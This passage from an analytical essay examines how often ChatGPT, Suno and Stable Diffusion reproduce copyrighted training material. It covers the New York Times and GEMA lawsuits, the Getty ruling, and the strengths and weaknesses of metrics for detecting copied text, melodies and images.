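The two averages in the bottom row have different denominators. OpenAI's expert included articles that yielded no text, while the 4.4% excludes them. Across all the articles in the lawsuit, the publishers' experts reproduced at most 2.6% × 4.4%, or about 0.11%, of the text, assuming the articles are of similar length. By that calculation, OpenAI's expert extracted about twenty times as much per article. He used roughly 500 prompts per article, while the publishers' experts averaged about 23 (250 million prompts for 10.8 million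 articles). He may also have counted shorter matches.

Nineteen articles are too few to reliably find rare cases of heavy memorization. If a model had memorized 1% of the articles in full, a random sample of 19 would miss all of them about 83% of the time.

OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the Google Books case, in which the plaintiffs pieced together up to 16% of a book from search results and still lost. However, the 16% is the most that anyone could recover from a book, while the 4.4% is an average, which could be low even if the experts had extracted a few articles in full.

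The authors' expert ran similar tests on books, using more than 5.3 million prompts. OpenAI says he obtained copied text in 0.53% of attempts, which would be about 28,000 outputs. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. That is as long as two or three ordinary news articles, though OpenAI stresses that it is only 0.62% of the book.

### How an output filter lowers the count

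OpenAI describes four kinds of measures against regurgitation in its brief on books. To reduce memorization, it removes repeated passages from the training data and adjusts training to discourage the model from learning individual passages too closely. To deal with text the model has already memorized, it trains the chatbot to refuse requests for copyrighted material and checks answers with a filter as the model writes them.

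Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training data would take too long, so OpenAI uses a compact index called a Bloom filter. The index starts as a long row of zeros. To add a passage, the software applies several formulas that each produce a position in the row, then sets those positions to one. To check a passage in an answer, it applies the same formulas and looks at the resulting positions. If any of them is zero, the passage is definitely not in the index. If all of them are ones, the passage is probably there, though other passages may have set the same positions by coincidence.

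OpenAI filled the index with passages that its own tests had shown to be prone to regurgitation, so the filter can't detect memorized passages that those tests missed. A basic Bloom filter also detects only exact matches, because changing one word of a passage changes the positions that the formulas give.

Suppose a model would copy an article in 100 of every million answers, and a filter blocks 95 of those copies. Users receive the other five, but anyone who can run the model without the filter will still get 100, because its weights haven't changed. Searching filtered conversations is therefore a sound way to count the copies that reached users, but it underestimates how much the model has memorized. Training the chatbot to refuse has a similar effect, as the comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 405B showed.

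The publishers wanted conversations from before OpenAI introduced the filter. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These and the original 20 million make up the 108 million conversations in OpenAI's briefs.

The published totals don't suggest that the filter was hiding most of the copying. If it had been, copies should be more common in the older conversations. But if the 68 alleged copies include the 24 that OpenAI's expert found, at most 44 came from the 88 million older conversations. That is a rate of at most 0.00005%, less than half the rate in the 20 million conversations.

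This comparison is rough, since OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 68 came from each set, and the experts may have used different definitions of a copy. The 20 million also include conversations from ChatGPT's first months, before the filter, so they don't show the filter's full effect. The number of answers the filter has blocked would measure that effect more directly, but OpenAI doesn't include it in its account.

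### Missing and altered conversations

The 20 million conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample leaves out conversations from business and university accounts, and from software that uses OpenAI's models directly. The most recent models in the case are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the results don't describe OpenAI's current models.

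The publishers argue that even for consumer chats in those two years, the sample is unreliable. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for the way it had handled the evidence. In that motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) make several complaints that affect the count:

- OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, some of them after Wang had ordered it in May 2025 to keep them. It compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable.
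- It replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a "processing error".
- These changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.
- It first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made the data "unusable". It supplied a version with fewer redactions a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended.

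Deleted conversations are a problem if they differ from the ones that remain. Law360's *OpenAI* reports Wang's example that someone who had used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles might have heard about the lawsuit and deleted the conversations. In that case the sample would contain too few copies however many conversations OpenAI supplied, even the 120 million that the publishers originally requested.

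Only extreme selective deletion would change the general picture, though. If users had deleted half of all conversations containing copied articles and hardly any others, the true rate would be about 0.00024%. For the true rate to be 0.01%, or one conversation in 10,000, users would have had to delete almost 99% of the conversations with copied articles.

Similarly, for the replaced conversations, a tenth of the sample, to have held nine tenths of the copies, their rate of copying would need to have been 81 times that of the rest. This is unlikely if they were a random tenth, but less so if, as the publishers say, they included an unusual number of web searches.

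The redactions could also lower the count. According to the News Plaintiffs, the later version still hides some of their names and web addresses. News reports contain many names, and redacting one in the middle of a copied paragraph splits one long match into two shorter ones. An expert who counts only unbroken matches above a certain length could then miss the copy entirely.

Much of the motion concerns what OpenAI told the court. For two years, the company had said it had no practical way to search its logs for the publishers' text. The publishers say an OpenAI employee testified in April 2026 that the company had already assembled 78 million conversations for its own tests by June 2023, with personal details removed, and had tools for searching them. "OpenAI lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court," the *Times*'s lead lawyer told The Philadelphia Inquirer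 (2026).

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argued that they had mischaracterized ordinary disputes over evidence (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

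The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as proven that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their articles. Such a ruling would penalize OpenAI for its conduct and establish the point for a jury, but it wouldn't provide a new estimate of how often copying happened.

### From 24 copies to all stored conversations

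Even a low rate of copying can mean many copies when a service has so many users. To estimate the total, we need to know what share of all conversations the sample represents, and press reports disagree. The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* puts it at 0.5% of the conversations OpenAI has preserved, while Tobitt's *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* (2025) puts it at less than 0.05%.

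If 20 million were 0.5% of its conversations, OpenAI would have about 4 billion. But the publishers' lawyers, quoted by MediaPost, say the company has admitted to keeping "tens of billions". Only the lower percentage fits that figure.

If the sample were 0.5% of the preserved conversations, its 24 copies would imply about 4,800 in total. At 0.05%, they imply about 48,000, and the true figure would be higher because the sample is less than 0.05% of the total. The count of 24 is also subject to chance. An expected count of about 15 to 36 could plausibly produce it, which gives a range of about 31,000 to 71,000 copies at 0.05%.

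These estimates assume that the sample represents everything OpenAI has stored, including conversations from other years and with other models. They also don't measure length, and most of the copies might be only a sentence or two. Still, the same evidence can be described as "24 in 20 million", which is more useful to someone asking how ChatGPT usually behaves, or as "tens of thousands of copies", which is more useful to a publisher asking how many times copying may have happened.

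### Copies that came from web pages

Since early 2023, ChatGPT has been able to search the web with a feature OpenAI calls Browse, a form of the retrieval-augmented generation described earlier. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, first returns links and short extracts, and ChatGPT then requests only the pages that look relevant.

The publishers call this "grounding" and object to it separately from training. A sentence copied from a fetched page isn't evidence that the model memorized it. Removing duplicates from the training data can't stop a model from copying an article it has just fetched, and a filter built from older training passages wouldn't catch text from newly published articles. OpenAI says it instead limits how many words from a single source can appear in an answer.

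Here, too, one can count how often the software fetches or stores a publisher's text, or how often users see that text in an answer. OpenAI says that in more than 96% of the cases in which the publishers accuse Browse of copying an article, Browse received only a short extract in Bing's search results and did not request the page. That figure concerns copies inside the system and doesn't show how many words reached users.

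OpenAI doesn't say whether any of its 24 copies came from conversations where ChatGPT had searched the web. To tell whether ChatGPT copied from memory or from search results, an expert would first check whether each conversation's log records a search, and then whether the copied words appear in the text ChatGPT received. Publication dates can also help, since the model can't have memorized an article published after its training ended.

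The News Plaintiffs say the 88 million older conversations contain no browsing data, so those conversations can't show how much copying comes from browsing. For evidence about browsing, the plaintiffs depend mainly on the sample of 20 million, which they want to stop OpenAI from using. They ask to keep using the sample themselves, but only to show how ChatGPT works and uses their articles, not to estimate how often it copies them.

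### Where the case stands

OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in 20 million on October 23, 2026, in its reply to the publishers' request for judgment. It also accused them of confusing training with web browsing. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the court had not yet ruled when OpenAI filed. (The two sides also disagree about fair use and about whether ChatGPT has cost the publishers any readers, which belongs with the evidence on market harm.)

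For now, the publishers are seeking judgment over copied answers only against Microsoft, whose Copilot chatbot uses OpenAI's models. PPC Land reports that they consider the same claim against OpenAI premature until the court decides whether to punish the company over the missing conversations.

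## Song lyrics, melodies and photographs: when courts call the model itself a copy

The *Times* and the other publishers argue mainly about what OpenAI copied to train its models and what ChatGPT showed to users. Courts in Germany and England have also had to decide whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. If it is, a company can infringe copyright just by storing or distributing the model, even if a filter blocks every copied answer.

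### Nine lyrics from ChatGPT

GEMA, which licenses music for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics and won most of its claims in November 2025 at the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I). The judgment, published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The lyrics, all of which were in OpenAI's training data, include Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's birthday song "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist".

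GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the first two verses. For some tests they set up custom versions of the chatbot with web search switched off, so the words had to come from the model's weights. They also told each custom version that it was an expert who could reproduce any lyric correctly and completely. That instruction might make the model more likely to attempt the lyrics, but it doesn't contain any of them.

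ChatGPT's versions of the lyrics contained mistakes. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared them with the originals and ruled out chance as the explanation for the similarity because the lyrics were so long and complex. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* explains that the mistakes didn't excuse OpenAI because the original elements were still recognisable. GEMA also argued that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personal rights. MME (2026) reports that the court rejected this claim because the errors weren't a serious enough infringement.

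OpenAI argued that users control what the model writes. The court accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes a copy, but held that simple questions like GEMA's don't shift responsibility to the user. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### Six songs from Suno

GEMA's second case concerned Suno, a US company whose software generates songs. This time only the music was in dispute. On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained all six works. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Latino Pop", and repeated each prompt many times. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, and the last column gives the total number of recordings.

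| Song | Prompts | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 8 |

GEMA submitted one recording of each song, chosen because it showed the infringement most clearly. It said that other recordings infringed too but didn't give them to the court, so the success rate for "Atemlos" could be as low as 1 in 352 or much higher.

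The court said that one recording per song was enough to show memorization. That is reasonable, since a model can't produce a long, close copy of a song even once without having learned it. But GEMA lost one of its claims because of the missing recordings. The right of "making available" covers works that people can access at a time of their choosing, and the court held that someone who may need 176 attempts doesn't have such access. It found an infringement of the broader right of communication to the public instead.

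The lyrics in the recordings are not evidence of memorization, because GEMA had typed them in. Suno argued that much of the music was not evidence either, because the number of syllables and the pattern of stresses in lyrics shape the melody. The court replied that lyrics do not determine pitch, harmony or tempo, and that the same words can become a slow ballad or a dance track. I find this convincing for pitch but less so for rhythm, which depends more on the words.

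### Comparing melodies

Word-matching methods don't transfer easily to music. If the notes C, D, E, C are played two semitones higher, they become D, E, F sharp, D. Comparing the notes position by position finds no matches, though listeners would hear the same tune. Comparing the steps between notes solves this problem, because both versions go up two semitones, up two and down four. But one wrong note in the middle of a melody changes two steps, and neither comparison accounts for rhythm or harmony.

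The court asked whether an average listener would recognise creative elements of the original in the output, and the judges counted themselves as average listeners. They used no numerical score and refused Suno's request for an independent expert, but they studied transcriptions that set the two melodies one above the other.

Some of Suno's melodies match the originals very closely. In the verse of "Forever Young", Suno's melody differs from the original by one auxiliary note, although Suno's version is twice as fast. In the verse of "Big in Japan", every note has a counterpart.

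"Rasputin" is much less clear. The original verse resembles a folk song, "Kâtibim", so the court found the song's originality in how it combines that verse with a new chorus in a major key. Suno's chorus moves to a different major key and has a different melody, which the judges described as a lower second voice to the original. They relied partly on its identical rhythm, the feature that the lyrics in the prompt could best explain.

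A useful baseline would be to give the same lyrics to a music model never trained on "Rasputin", or to several composers who didn't know it, and see how often they arrived at the same rhythm. The judgment mentions a more systematic study of Suno, *Bob's Confetti* by Roh and colleagues (2025), which scored melody, rhythm and harmony automatically and also used human listeners. When the study replaced the lyrics with similar-sounding nonsense, Suno still produced music close to the original songs. This suggests that the sound of the words can be enough to trigger a memorized song.

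### MP3s, JPEGs and model weights

Suno said that its model held only learned patterns, and that its parameters had too little space to store even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had sued over only six songs.

The judges compared the model with MP3 and JPEG files. An MP3 file discards sounds that people can barely hear, and European law still treats it as a copy. In some JPEG files, a picture's information is scattered throughout the file. By analogy, a song can be in the weights even though some detail is missing and nobody can identify the numbers that store it.

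The comparison to an MP3 is weaker for playback, because a music player produces the same song from the file every time, without needing the lyrics. The court answered that the model itself is deterministic, since the same input always gives the same probabilities and only the software's choice among them is random. This is true, but the probability is just as fixed for a melody that the model would produce once in a trillion attempts. A fixed probability is evidence of a stored song only if it is high enough. The court's better argument is that copyright law doesn't require a copy to play back reliably.

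The judgment treats several acts as separate infringements:

- copying the songs in the United States to train the model
- storing them in the model on servers in Germany
- offering the model to the public
- producing and communicating the recognisable recordings

German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court held that this exception can cover preparing training data but doesn't cover a song that remains in the finished model. It also held that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading.

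The court applied US law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use. As PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* explains, the court distinguished the two California rulings in favour of AI companies because the judges in those cases had seen no comparable copies in the outputs. Evidence of memorization therefore also affected the ruling on training. The court added that "not all models memorize their training data", so its reasoning doesn't imply that every model trained on copyrighted music infringes.

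The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (7 September 2026) reported that Suno still had time to appeal the decision and would probably do so. The Munich judges declined to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice in both the Suno and OpenAI cases. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges in the OpenAI case noted that a Hungarian case already pending there would clarify some of the same points.

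### Photographs in London and news in Delhi

A week before the ruling on ChatGPT, the High Court in London decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the agency Getty Images. Getty had sued Stability AI, the model's developer. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over copied outputs. It also dropped its claim over training, because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain.

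That left a claim that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying the photographs, whether or not any remained in the weights. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the law could apply to intangible things such as models. But she held that an infringing copy has to contain a copy, and found that the weights didn't store Getty's photographs.

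I think the Munich and London rulings conflict less than The Freelance suggests when it calls them directly contradictory, because the two courts had different evidence. GEMA presented outputs that matched particular songs, while Getty's argument didn't depend on proving the model had memorized any particular photograph. Researchers have extracted near-exact copies of pictures from Stable Diffusion, as the next section describes, and a photographer who could do the same with their own picture might win even under Smith's reasoning. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and PPC Land reported in August 2026 that no appeal court had yet ruled on the question in either country.

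The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, and Justice Amit Bansal's 2026 ruling was India's first on whether training a language model infringes copyright. In *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Srinivas and Vinu (2026) call the result a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The difference between memory and retrieval is especially important for news, because a chatbot with web search may copy a report from a page it has just fetched rather than from its training data. GEMA's lawyers avoided this problem by switching off web search.

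### Can a statistical pattern be a copy?

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, either directly or with the aid of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work fits this definition. People can't read a novel by looking at a model's weights, but the same is true of the magnetic patterns on a hard disk.

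OpenAI argued in Munich that its models reflect statistical patterns from the whole training set and don't store specific texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*. The models do reflect such patterns, but it doesn't follow that they store no specific texts. A pattern that gives nearly 100% probability to each successive word of a song records the song. Suno came close to conceding this when it told the court that if the training data contain several versions of a work, the model learns a stronger link between the lyrics or title and the music, so a prompt that includes them tends to produce similar music.

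A better objection to calling the model a copy is that a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any text, including books that nobody has written yet. If a model contained every text it could conceivably produce, it would contain nearly every text, so courts need some way to distinguish real copies from texts the model is very unlikely to produce.

US courts haven't yet decided when a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper predict that they will find a copy only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They think this is the most likely result under current law but an unsatisfying policy. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases.) The Munich court's rule is broader. The court noted that an average user could get the songs from Suno, but said a copy would exist even if extracting them took special knowledge and full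 access to the model's parameters.

### How many attempts are "straightforward"?

A court that adopted Lemley and Cooper's test would have to decide how many attempts to allow. The "careless people" sentence from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much depends on this. Given the same opening, Llama 1 30B completes it exactly 35.2% of the time and Phi 4 about 1.6% of the time. The formula for repeated attempts gives these chances of at least one exact copy:

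| Attempts | Llama 1 30B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 99% | 15% |
| 176 | almost 100% | 94% |

If the test requires a better than even chance of success, neither Llama nor Phi 4 contains a copy of the sentence when one attempt is allowed. With ten attempts, only Llama does, and with the 176 attempts GEMA made for "Atemlos", both do.

The court would also have to decide how much of the work a user may supply in the prompt. The percentages above assume that the user types the real opening of the sentence, and they would probably be much lower if the user gave only the novel's title. GEMA needed only titles to get lyrics from ChatGPT, so extracting them was straightforward by almost any standard. With Suno, GEMA supplied all of the words but none of the melody, so whether it supplied much of the work depends on whether the court counts the lyrics or only the melody.

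The chance of extracting a passage also depends on how many errors a court allows. Llama 1 13B is about as likely to produce a slightly wrong version of the *Gatsby* passage as the exact text, so counting both roughly doubles the chance on one attempt, to 29.1%. The German judges accepted recognisable versions with wrong words or notes, but didn't say how many mistakes would be too many.

Finally, a court would have to decide whether to test the model alone or the product customers use, including its filters. If the test applied to the product, the same weights might count as a copy when a company released them for download but not when it kept them behind a filter.

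### Why short works are harder

The Munich court ruled out coincidence in the OpenAI case because the lyrics were long and complex. That reasoning is less reliable for a chorus or a short tune, since the tests of OLMo 2 32B showed that a model is much more likely to guess 10 tokens correctly than 50.

Because lyrics repeat, reproducing a song is weaker evidence of memorization than its word count suggests. A 200-word song might contain a 30-word chorus four times. Once the model has written the chorus, it can copy it from its own output, so the three repeats are hardly any evidence of memorization. That leaves 110 words, and rhyme makes some of those easier to guess.

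The same problem affects melodies. Suppose a composer in some style has four equally likely choices for each new note. An eight-note tune has seven choices after its first note, so the chance of matching a given tune is 1 in 4⁷, or 1 in 16,384. If someone generated 352 recordings, each with one such tune, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one matched by coincidence. With sixteen-note tunes, that chance would be about one in three million. These figures are only rough, because real notes aren't equally likely or independent. They suggest that coincidence can't explain a match as long as the verse of "Forever Young", but that a match of a few notes, picked from hundreds of recordings, is weak evidence.

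Researchers also cannot apply the strict rules designed for books. The near-verbatim measure used for *Harry Potter* discards any match shorter than 100 words, so a perfect copy of a 60-word children's song would score zero. Lowering the minimum would capture the song, but it would also capture more coincidental matches.

It is better to consider how predictable the words are as well as how many there are. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is only five words long, but a model that had never seen the sentence would be very unlikely to produce it. A match with a birthday song made up of common good wishes would have to be much longer to be equally convincing evidence of copying.

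## Near-duplicate images from Stable Diffusion

An exact-match test, the usual starting point for text, would find almost no copying in images. A 512-by-512-pixel colour picture consists of 786,432 numbers, three per pixel, and saving it as a JPEG file changes many of them slightly without visibly changing the picture. An image generator that has memorized a photograph also starts from different random noise each time, so its copies differ slightly from the original and from each other. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure of similarity and decide how high a score counts as a copy.

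### 109 copies from 175 million images

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known search for copies in Stable Diffusion, the model in Getty's London case. Later papers cite it as Carlini et al. Stable Diffusion's training images were public, so the researchers could check each suspected copy against the original.

They measured the distance between two images pixel by pixel, with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1:

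*distance = √(average squared difference between corresponding values)*

If every value is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG produces a distance of about 0.02. The researchers counted an output as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" focused on images that occurred many times in the training data, because models memorize those far more often. Comparing 160 million images with each other pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing, so the researchers used CLIP, an embedding model that reduces each image to 512 numbers, to find images with similar embeddings. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total.

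Images generated from the same caption normally differ, so a group of nearly identical ones suggests memorization. The researchers flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images all closely matched one another. To compare two images, they cut each into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles, because plain pixel distance had matched too many images that shared little more than a grey background.

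They then compared the flagged images with the training data and confirmed 94 copies within the 0.15 limit. They also inspected the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye, which brought the total to 109. Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% of the originals had an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

The 109 copies came from 0.03% of the captions tested, or about one in 3,200. They are 0.00007% of the training set, or about one image in 1.5 million, but that figure counts more than 159 million untested images as not reproduced. Both percentages also leave out any picture that appeared fewer than 10 times in 500 attempts. For each caption that passed, at least 2% of the outputs showed the same picture, so a user who typed that caption would need 50 attempts or fewer on average to get the picture.

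With the same method, Nasr and colleagues extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images from Google's Imagen. This 2.3% rate isn't comparable with Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, because the 350,000 images tested on Stable Diffusion included many with fewer duplicates. Their test of unusual images is better evidence that the models differ. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 training images least similar to the rest, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such images.

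### Searching for copied parts

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, looked for a broader kind of copying. They counted an output as copying if it contained an object or background that also appeared in a training image, with at most minor changes. They generated one image from each of 9,000 randomly chosen captions and searched 12 million training images for the closest match to each output.

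Their main measure was SSCD (self-supervised copy detection). Its developers trained an embedding model to give an image and its altered versions similar lists of numbers, and different images dissimilar lists. Identical images score 1. About 170 of the 9,000 outputs (1.88%) scored above 0.5, and Somepalli and colleagues saw a significant amount of copying among them.

This is about 60 times the 0.03% that Nasr and colleagues found, even though Nasr's team chose the captions most likely to produce copies. The rate is higher mainly because Somepalli and colleagues counted partial copies and didn't require the same picture to appear repeatedly. Their figure is probably still too low, since they searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of Stable Diffusion's training data.

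None of the outputs matched the picture its caption came from, so a test that compared each output only with that picture would have found no copying. Barmina and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text.

### The same room with a different painting

One recurring match was a sofa that Stable Diffusion produced about 20% of the time when Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt. Online shops paste many artworks into the same photograph of a room, so the room can occur in the training data far more often than any of the artworks.

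Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, got Stable Diffusion to produce two furnished rooms without a prompt. They added noise to an image and had the model remove it, repeating this thousands of times. The image settled on one room for more than 2,000 cycles and later on another. The furniture stayed in place while details such as the artwork on the wall kept changing. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping sites.

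Suppose a training image shows a print of a tiger above a sofa, and an output shows the same room with a print of a ship. The print fills exactly 4 of 16 equal tiles. Pixel values typically differ by 0.4 inside the print and are identical everywhere else.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pixel distance, whole image | √(0.25 × 0.4²) = 0.20 |
| Pixel distance, worst tile | 0.40 |
| Structural similarity | about 0.75 |
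| Share of tiles copied | 12 of 16, or 75% |

Three quarters of the picture is an exact copy, but its pixel distance of 0.20 is over the 0.15 limit, so the output doesn't count as a copy. If the ship's colours were closer to the tiger's, with a typical difference of 0.25, the distance would be 0.125 and the output would count. Whether the copied room is detected therefore depends on the colours of the part that isn't copied. Using the tile that differs most from the original makes this worse, because that tile is always inside the print.

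### What the other measures miss

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small windows at the same position in two images. For windows m and n, it uses their average brightness (μ), the variance of their pixel values (σ²) and the covariance between them (σₘₙ):

*SSIM = (2μₘμₙ + c₁)(2σₘₙ + c₂) / ((μₘ² + μₙ² + c₁)(σₘ² + σₙ² + c₂))*

The constants c₁ and c₂ only prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1. In the example, the windows covering the room score 1 and those covering the print score close to 0, so the average is about 0.75. SSIM fails when a copy has shifted position, because it then compares the wrong windows. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) reports that, in a test on brain scans, SSIM was almost perfect on aligned pairs but did badly after random flips and rotations.

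Learned perceptual distance, or LPIPS, compares features that a neural network calculates from each image, so small pixel changes matter less. However, it rates images with similar textures and colours as closer, so it could rank a different room with the same colour scheme above a copied room with a new print.

CLIP's developers trained it to match images with captions, so its embeddings mostly reflect what a picture shows. The tiger and ship rooms would get a high CLIP score, but so might a new photograph of someone else's living room. Somepalli and colleagues tested this weakness by keeping a random square from a photograph and having a generator fill in the other 80%. They scored how well each embedding model found the original in a search, with 100 as a perfect result. CLIP scored 9 and SSCD scored 96. When the task was to find other pictures of the same thing in a general collection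 of photographs, CLIP scored 62 and SSCD scored 31.

SSCD has trouble detecting partial copies because it describes the whole image with one list of numbers, called an embedding. Somepalli and colleagues give the example of an output that combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. Under any ordinary distance, the two photographs can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the output. If the photographs are 0.9 apart, the output must be at least 0.45 from one of them, so the measure can't show both as close matches. To address this, they split the embedding into chunks and scored only the best-matching pair of chunks.

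Another approach is to combine several measures. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, merged features for local layout, overall meaning and texture into one score, and counted a pair as a copy above 0.938. They altered one generated image in ten ways and compared each version with the same training image. These are some of the results:

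| Change to the output | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSCD | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.677 | 0.233 | 0.680 | 0.974 |
| 20% crop | 0.570 | 0.335 | 0.577 | 0.970 |
| Mirrored | 0.556 | 0.373 | 0.404 | 0.886 |
| 10% covered | 0.642 | 0.315 | 0.391 | 0.748 |
| Rotated 30° | 0.207 | 0.615 | 0.489 | 0.939 |

Chen and colleagues call the combined score robust because it stays high, but by their own threshold the altered image still counts as a copy in only three of the ten cases. With SSCD at a threshold of 0.5, the number is two. This is a single pair of images, and the full test set contained only about 25 exact or nearly exact copies, so the evidence that combining measures solves the problem is weak.

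### Measuring how much of the picture is copied

Some newer detectors compare regions within images. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) used software to separate each image's foreground from its background. They compared the whole images first, then the foregrounds, then the backgrounds. If the software treated the print as the foreground, their method would label the ship picture "background memorization".

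Di and colleagues consider a copied background less harmful than a copied foreground. That is reasonable for a plain backdrop, but if the background is a photograph of a room, the photographer might own the copyright in it. Distinguishing the two kinds of copying did reveal a weakness in methods for removing memorized images from a model. Most of these methods eliminated over 90% of whole-image copies, but copied foregrounds persisted.

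In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) measured the copied area more directly in images based on famous paintings, album covers, photographs and films. They cut the output and the original into 16 tiles each and compared each output tile with every tile of the original to find its best match. Their local reuse score is the share of output tiles whose best match has an embedding similarity above 0.6.

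The score was checked on pairs of images with a known amount of overlap, built from 100 famous still images. The table gives averages, with the range across the 100 images in brackets. The last column is PDF-Embedding, an existing measure that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 5, how much two images resemble each other.

| True overlap | Local reuse | SSCD | PDF-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.97 (0.94–1.00) | 0.95 (0.94–0.98) | 4.7 (4–5) |
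| 50% | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.63 (0.41–0.71) | 2.9 (0–4) |
| 25% | 0.27 (0.20–0.34) | 0.22 (0.16–0.48) | 1.4 (0–3) |
| None | 0.02 (0.00–0.08) | 0.04 (0.00–0.11) | 1.0 (0–2) |

For images with a quarter copied, the SSCD score never reached the 0.5 threshold that Somepalli and colleagues used. The local reuse measure stayed close to the true share throughout, but the test favored it because the researchers had made the pairs by moving tiles from one image to another, whereas a generator can copy an irregular shape and change its size. When people rated reuse in 1,000 pairs with generated images, their ratings correlated well with the score overall (0.71) but only weakly for intermediate amounts of reuse (0.35).

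Real outputs also showed how little an overall resemblance score says about copied area. Among images based on still works, those with the top PDF-Embedding score of 5 had local reuse anywhere from 0.04 to 0.93. Stable Diffusion 3's version of *Napoleon Crossing the Alps*, for example, scored high for resemblance because it kept the painting's arrangement, but it changed the perspective and details and reused very little. Low reuse doesn't rule out infringement, because copyright can protect an original arrangement too. (That painting is long out of copyright, and the next section covers copied style and characters.)

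### False alarms and misses

Lowering a threshold catches more copies but also flags more new images. To compare measures fairly, researchers often set each threshold so that the measure wrongly flags the same share of new images, usually 1%, and report how many copies it catches. Di and colleagues did this with 1,500 Stable Diffusion images they had labelled by hand. Multi-scale SSIM repeats the SSIM comparison at several resolutions.

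| Task | SSIM | Multi-scale SSIM | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling whole copies from new images | 89.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Telling partial copies from new images | 30.0% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| Telling whole copies from partial ones | 51.7% | 52.8% | 48.9% |

SSCD was excellent at separating partial copies from new images here, but with thresholds taken from earlier work, it classified only 66% of those images correctly. Those thresholds may be too high, since the pairs with known overlap show that partial copies can score below 0.5 and still score far above unrelated images.

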